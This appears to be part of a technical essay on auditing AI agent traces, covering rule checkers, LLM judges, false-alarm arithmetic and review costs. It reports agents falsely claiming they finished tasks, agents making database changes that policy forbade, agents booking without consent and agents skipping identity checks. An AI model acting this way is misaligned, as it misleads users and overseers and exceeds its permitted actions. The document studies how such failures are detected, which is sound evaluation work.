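Tolerating departures from an expected path is easiest to justify when there are several good ways to do a task. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a guide to testing coding agents, warns that a model may take an unexpected but correct path through a complex task. It recommends judging whether the steps solved the problem safely instead of enforcing a fixed sequence of tool calls. Anthropic similarly notes that checks written in code can reject valid variations.

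The AgentPex traces give little reason to assume that an agent that often breaks one rule will also break more important ones, though three models are a small sample. Claude constantly broke the rule about messages alongside tool calls but never skipped a required identity check, while o4-mini did the reverse. An auditor who ranked these models by their breaches of the message rule would have trusted the wrong one with customer accounts.

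It matters more whether the auditor can detect the harm in some other way. A program can redo every sum in a trace, so she can flag the wrong ones and just count the skipped calculator calls. She can't check consent this way, because the database doesn't record whether the customer had a chance to refuse. An identity check is also useful only if the agent applies it to every caller, because the agent can't tell in advance which ones are impostors.

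### Mandatory and advisory rules

To address this dispute, Sharma and colleagues suggest replacing a single long prompt with a structured policy that separates mandatory constraints from optional guidance. AgentPex doesn't make that distinction when it extracts rules. Its instructions treat both "must" and "should" as signs of a rule, so firm requirements and mild preferences can end up in the same list.

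AgentPex asks its judges to grade the severity of each breach, but these grades aren't a good substitute. The judge treats a breach of an output rule, such as a requirement for consent, as severe only if it affects the final state. The unapproved 7:10 booking would probably count as moderate because the customer wanted that flight. An airline might reasonably consider any booking without consent a severe breach.

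With marked rules, the airline's list might look like this:

| Rule | Mark | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Get an explicit yes before a change | Mandatory | Flags every breach |
| Verify identity before using an account | Mandatory | Flags every breach |
| Use the calculator for sums | Advisory | Flags wrong sums and tracks how often the agent skips the tool |
| Give no subjective comments | Advisory | Tracks the rate and reads a sample |
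| Send no message alongside a tool call | Depends on the software | Asks the developer what the rule protects |

The last rule shows why the owner should assign the marks. If the airline's software sometimes loses a message sent alongside a tool call, the rule should be mandatory, because a customer could miss an important warning. If the rule only keeps the logs tidy, it could be advisory. A language model that reads the prompt may be unable to determine which case applies.

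Owners may mark every rule as mandatory because that seems safer. Requiring a short reason for each mark would help limit this, since a rule whose purpose nobody can explain probably shouldn't trigger an alarm every time the agent breaks it. Developers also need to decide whether to show the agent the marks, because an agent that sees them may treat every advisory rule as permission to skip a step.

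Marking which rules are mandatory can't correct a bad rule. In the reflection programme, the designers might well have marked the activity goals as mandatory, because they wanted people to settle on a plan. An auditor would then have flagged an agent that accepted "I'm not sure" and moved on, even though Nepal and colleagues now recommend doing that.

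## False alarms, missed failures and the cost of review

Even when every rule is a good one, a checker will sometimes report a breach that never happened, and each extra rule gives it another chance to do so. AgentPex extracted 104 output and transition rules for its airline example. Sharma and colleagues don't report how often its judges wrongly flag a rule in a clean run, so let us assume a rate of 0.5 per cent per rule, with independent errors. The share of clean runs with at least one false flag is then

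1 − 0.995^104 ≈ 0.41.

A checker that is right 99.5 per cent of the time on each rule would therefore wrongly flag about two in five clean runs. To wrongly flag only one in 20, it would need an error rate of about one in 2,000 on each rule.

False flags are probably not independent, because AgentPex gives a judge all the rules of one kind in a single request, and a judge that misreads a run may raise several false flags at once. The false flags would then be concentrated in fewer runs, but the average would still be 0.52 per clean run (104 × 0.005).

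The AgentPex spot check found no false alarms among 13 flags, but the true share of false flags could still be as high as about 21 per cent (1 − 0.05^(1/13), at 95 per cent confidence). That share also depends on how often the agent breaks rules. Suppose an agent breaks five rules per run and the checker raises about one false flag every two runs. Then only about one flag in ten is false, and a sample of 13 would contain no false flags about a quarter of the time. If a better agent breaks one rule in every 20 runs, about nine in ten of the same checker's flags will be false.

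Checks written in code don't misread a trace, but they can be too strict. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a rule requiring a fixed sequence of steps caught all 50 runs with a wrong tool and raised no false alarms on the clean test runs. But it also flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that the study's checker had passed.

### Rare failures and chance patterns

A detector that measures departure from normal makes one decision per run, so its false alarms don't add up across many rules. Its main difficulty is that failures are rare. Suppose 2 per cent of 10,000 runs fail, and a detector catches half the failures and flags 10 per cent of the good runs. It flags 100 of the 200 failures and 980 of the 9,800 good runs, so about 9 per cent of its 1,080 alarms are real.

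Naagarajan and Streif give the general formula. If π is the base rate of failures, R the recall and F the share of good runs flagged, then

precision = Rπ / (Rπ + F(1 − π)).

The combined detector caught 63.2 per cent of failures while flagging 10 per cent of good runs. Its precision was about 98 per cent on a dataset where 87 per cent of runs had failed. Precision would drop to 25 per cent if 5 per cent of runs failed, and to 6 per cent if 1 per cent did. A stricter threshold that flags 5 per cent of good runs would raise precision to 38 and 10 per cent in those two cases, but the detector would catch only 57.6 per cent of failures.

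Such a detector can still save a reviewer a lot of time. In the example with 10,000 runs, the 1,080 flagged runs contain 100 failures, while 1,080 runs chosen at random would contain about 22. The reviewer can also start with the highest-scoring runs, where failures are usually more concentrated, and stop when her time runs out. Naagarajan and Streif recommend setting the threshold according to the number of alerts a team can handle.

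The other 100 failures are among the 8,920 runs that the detector didn't flag. If the reviewer also reads 300 of those at random, she can expect to find about three. That is enough for a rough estimate of how many failures the detector misses, and one of the three may be a kind of failure she hasn't seen before.

Recurring patterns can cause false alarms because an auditor who tests many of them will find some that appear linked to failure by chance. If she tests 15 harmless patterns independently at the 5 per cent significance level, the chance that at least one appears linked to failure is 1 − 0.95^15, or 54 per cent. One mistaken pattern produces an alarm on every run that contains it, as TraceProbe's "no final validation" would have done on more than 1,100 successful runs. But the auditor can dismiss all those alarms at once after checking the pattern on new runs with known outcomes.

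### How LLM judges miss failures

Many of these methods rely on an LLM judge at some stage. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Laksh Advani tested whether judges can recognise false success, where the agent wrongly reports that it has finished. He gave five judges a sample of 295 τ²-bench runs and tried five prompting strategies. Some judges also received the benchmark's own specification of the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result in every case:

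| What the judge received | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| The whole run | 0.576 |
| The run without the agent's last message | 0.640 |
| The whole run and a checklist | 0.576 |
| Only the customer's requests and the tool records | 0.605 |
| The whole run, with instructions to go through it turn by turn | 0.590 |
| The whole run and the task specification | 0.632 |

Confident language seems to have swayed the judges' scores. Advani also compared false successes with honest failures, where the agent admitted it couldn't complete the task. Since both groups had failed, scoring on outcome alone should have given an AUROC near 0.5. The figures were between 0.18 and 0.30, because the judges usually rated the honest runs as more likely to have failed.

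A simple classifier based on words and word pairs reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. Unlike the judges, it had learned from labelled examples of false success. Its AUROC fell to about 0.67 to 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse.

Advani overstates the classifier's advantage by claiming that it finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. When each flagged 10 per cent of runs, the classifier found 72 per cent of the false successes with a precision of 50 per cent, and the judge found 13 per cent with a precision of 58 per cent. These figures imply that false successes made up about 7 per cent of the classifier's test set and 45 per cent of the judge's (flag rate times precision, divided by recall). At that 45 per cent share, even a perfect judge that flags 10 per cent of runs can find only 22 per cent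 of the false successes. The classifier's higher AUROC is better evidence of its advantage.

The judges in that study are no longer the best available. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) also tested a newer one. Im ran agents 2,160 times on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the main judge. GPT-4.1 mini gave the same verdict on a second reading of a run 98.2 per cent of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's outcome score on only 56.2 per cent of runs. A majority vote over repeated readings would therefore not help much.

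Im and a colleague then labelled 120 runs by hand. Their labels, weighted to represent the full set, imply that the judge wrongly passed 39.9 per cent of all runs and wrongly failed 1.8 per cent. In 11 of the 120 runs, the agent had changed the database when the policy required it to refuse, for example by cancelling a booking that didn't qualify. The judge passed all 11, even when it had the policy text.

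GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge in the study, passed six of the 11 failed runs. When given the policy text, it caught all 11, but it also marked most of the correct runs as failures.

A check with no language model also caught all 11. It tests only whether the task called for a database change and whether one occurred. But someone must first establish which tasks call for a change, which was much of the judge's work. The check would also pass an agent that changed the wrong booking.

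People found some of these judgements hard too. The two annotators had a kappa of only 0.31 on whether a run complied with the policy, even after they met to agree on the criteria. Labelling every run "compliant" would have matched 68.8 per cent of their final labels, and none of Im's four main methods matched more.

### Judging one rule at a time

A judge that rates a whole run has to recall every requirement, find the relevant evidence and decide how much each problem matters. Checking one rule against one passage removes most of that work, and Sharma and colleagues argue that a smaller, cheaper model could do the check. Judging each criterion separately may also keep a polite closing message from influencing every verdict. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgments for this reason, citing the halo effect in human ratings. According to *SESSE* (2026), a person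 or a second model can also recheck one verdict without repeating the whole evaluation.

In tests by Alamdari and colleagues, accuracy fell as the number of rules in a request rose from 1 to 20. But judges can do well on a narrow question. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of agents that must follow banking rules, used two judges to look for messages in which the agent denied something it had done. The judges agreed closely with a human coder on 100 runs, with kappas of 0.81 and 0.92.

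High raw agreement is weaker evidence. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a judge and human raters gave exactly the same score on 91.8 per cent of 1,080 separate items. That sounds excellent, but agreement can be high by chance if most items get the same score. For example, *AgentLTL* (2026) compared an LLM judge with a coded check on whether the trace supported an agent's answer. The judge accepted 6.4 per cent of answers and the code 20.9 per cent. If they had decided at random at those rates, they would have agreed on

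0.064 × 0.209 + 0.936 × 0.791 ≈ 75 per cent

of answers. They actually agreed on 77.6 per cent, for a kappa of only 0.09.

Narrow questions can also go badly wrong. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, used an LLM judge for four of the 20 rules in a flight-booking test. Two annotators labelled 208 of its cases and agreed almost perfectly with each other, but the judge matched them on only 39.6 per cent. Its precision depended heavily on the rule:

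| Breach the judge reported | Precision |
|---|---|
| Not mentioning premium options | 65% |
| Revealing internal prices | 18% |
| Not suggesting a round trip | 12% |
| Changing a booking without explicit confirmation | 0% |

The last result probably occurred because the agent hardly ever changed anything. In one set of test runs, it made 461 searches and only nine calls to hold or book a flight, so most of the judge's reports of missing consent must have concerned changes that never took place. Ordinary code could first check whether a booking had changed and call the judge only if it had.

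The judge also needs the right evidence. Im tested a verifier that checked the agent's changes before they took effect. In the runs that Im traced, the verifier rejected valid requests because the summary it was given left out facts such as the order's status and the customer's login. An auditor can cause the same error by sending a judge a short passage that omits an earlier step.

Splitting a run into steps can hide failures too. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, compared a judge that read the whole run with one that looked at each screenshot separately and passed a criterion if any screenshot seemed to satisfy it. The screenshot judge wrongly passed 188 criteria, and the whole-run judge wrongly passed 79. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), cites evidence that whole-answer judges with detailed criteria do better on tasks that require completeness,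 because omissions are hard to see in fragments. For example, a judge has to read the whole conversation to check a rule like "answer every question the customer asked".

It therefore seems best to ask about one rule at a time and choose evidence that suits each rule. *NOMOS* also supports leaving countable conditions to code. When its judge disagreed with a coded checker, the judge was wrong about structural clauses in 30 of 77 cases. But code alone still misses many faults. The coded policy checks in *AgentTrustCI* (2026) raised no false alarms on 25 good traces but caught only 10 of 30 faults.

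### The cost per trace and per alarm

AgentPex makes about nine model calls per trace and uses 77,621 tokens (roughly, word fragments), most of them input. Checking a trace takes 139 seconds and costs about $0.019, so checking 10,000 would cost about $190. An operator could process many traces in parallel. Sharma and colleagues add a one-off extraction of about 35,000 tokens for each system prompt.

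Human time is likely to cost far more. Sharma and colleagues don't measure it, so the review times below are assumptions: five minutes to judge a whole run, and one minute to compare a flagged rule with the relevant line of the trace. The alarm counts come from the two examples above, in which 9,800 of 10,000 runs are good.

| What the reviewer reads | Items | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
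| Every run | 10,000 | 5 | 833 |
| All alarms from the departure detector | 1,080 | 5 | 90 |
| False flags from the rule checker | 5,096 | 1 | 85 |

The rule checker raises nearly five times as many alarms, but reviewing them takes about the same total time because each one points to a particular rule and line. At an assumed $40 an hour, dismissing its false alarms would cost about $3,400, or 18 times the bill for running AgentPex. A more expensive judge could pay for itself if it raised fewer false alarms.

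Review may take longer than five minutes per run. If the AgentRx annotators' 62.5 hours cover all 170 traces, they spent about 22 minutes on each, although they also had to find and classify the critical failure. At that speed, reviewing the departure detector's alarms would take nearly 400 hours.

### Alert fatigue

Reviewers who see too many false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. At a precision of 9 per cent, about one in seven batches of 20 alarms would contain no real failures. Sharma and colleagues expect this problem wherever a tool reports minor style lapses alongside serious security breaches. They recommend sorting alarms by severity, merging duplicates, and showing trends instead of single events.

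Severity tiers can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose an airline marks ten of its 104 rules as mandatory and sends reviewers an alarm only for those. With the same assumed error rate of 0.5 per cent per rule, the share of clean runs with a false alarm falls from 41 per cent to about 5 per cent.

The airline can still track how often the checker flags each of the other 94 rules. If the checker flags a rule in 0.5 per cent of runs by an agent that never breaks it, those flags are all errors. A rise to 3 per cent after an update deserves attention, even though some of the flags are still wrong.

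Grouping alarms by rule also reduces reading. Of 723 violations in the AgentPex results, 449 were cases of the agent sending text alongside a tool call, so one entry with a count and a few examples could replace 62 per cent of the list. But a reviewer who reads three harmless examples may dismiss the whole group, including a message that a customer needed and never saw. Breaches of mandatory rules, such as skipped identity checks, should therefore be listed individually.

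Operators also need a record of the alarms they dismiss. Naagarajan and Streif warn that someone could use a cheap detector to find failed runs and quietly discard them. Keeping the alarms in the audit trail would make that visible.

### Comparing AUROC figures

It is tempting to rank detectors by their published AUROCs, but those figures come from different tests:

| Method | AUROC | What it had to separate | Learned from labelled failures? |
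|---|---|---|---|
| Output-rule score, Sharma and colleagues | 0.680 | Failed and successful outcomes of three models | No |
| Activation distance, Naagarajan and Streif | 0.787 | Failed and successful runs of one small model | No |
| Word classifier, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* | 0.83 | False successes and real successes, with honest failures left out | Yes |
| Automaton-based classifier, Cho and colleagues | 0.941 | Failed and successful telecom runs | Yes |

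The classifier in the last row isn't necessarily better than the rule score in the first, because telecom failures may be easier to recognise and the rule score was designed to find broken rules, not bad outcomes.

Even scores from a single study can measure different things. Advani's classifier scored 0.95 on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, and 0.83 on τ²-bench. But the AppWorld test measured how well the classifier separated false successes from honest failures, and it included no successful runs. An operator who wants to find failures among mostly good runs can't conclude much from the higher score.

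Two results from the same benchmark are not necessarily comparable. SILENT-Bench and the CatchBench study by Zhao and colleagues both use 660 τ-bench runs, but 596 failed in the first and 363 in the second. The failures in one set may also be easier to recognise than those in the other. CatchBench also scored detectors on unfinished runs, starting with the first quarter, and found every method "weak and late" on τ-bench.

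To compare the detectors fairly, an operator should test them on the same labelled sample of its own runs. If its reviewers can read 50 runs a day, the most useful figure is the number of failures among the 50 runs each detector ranks highest.
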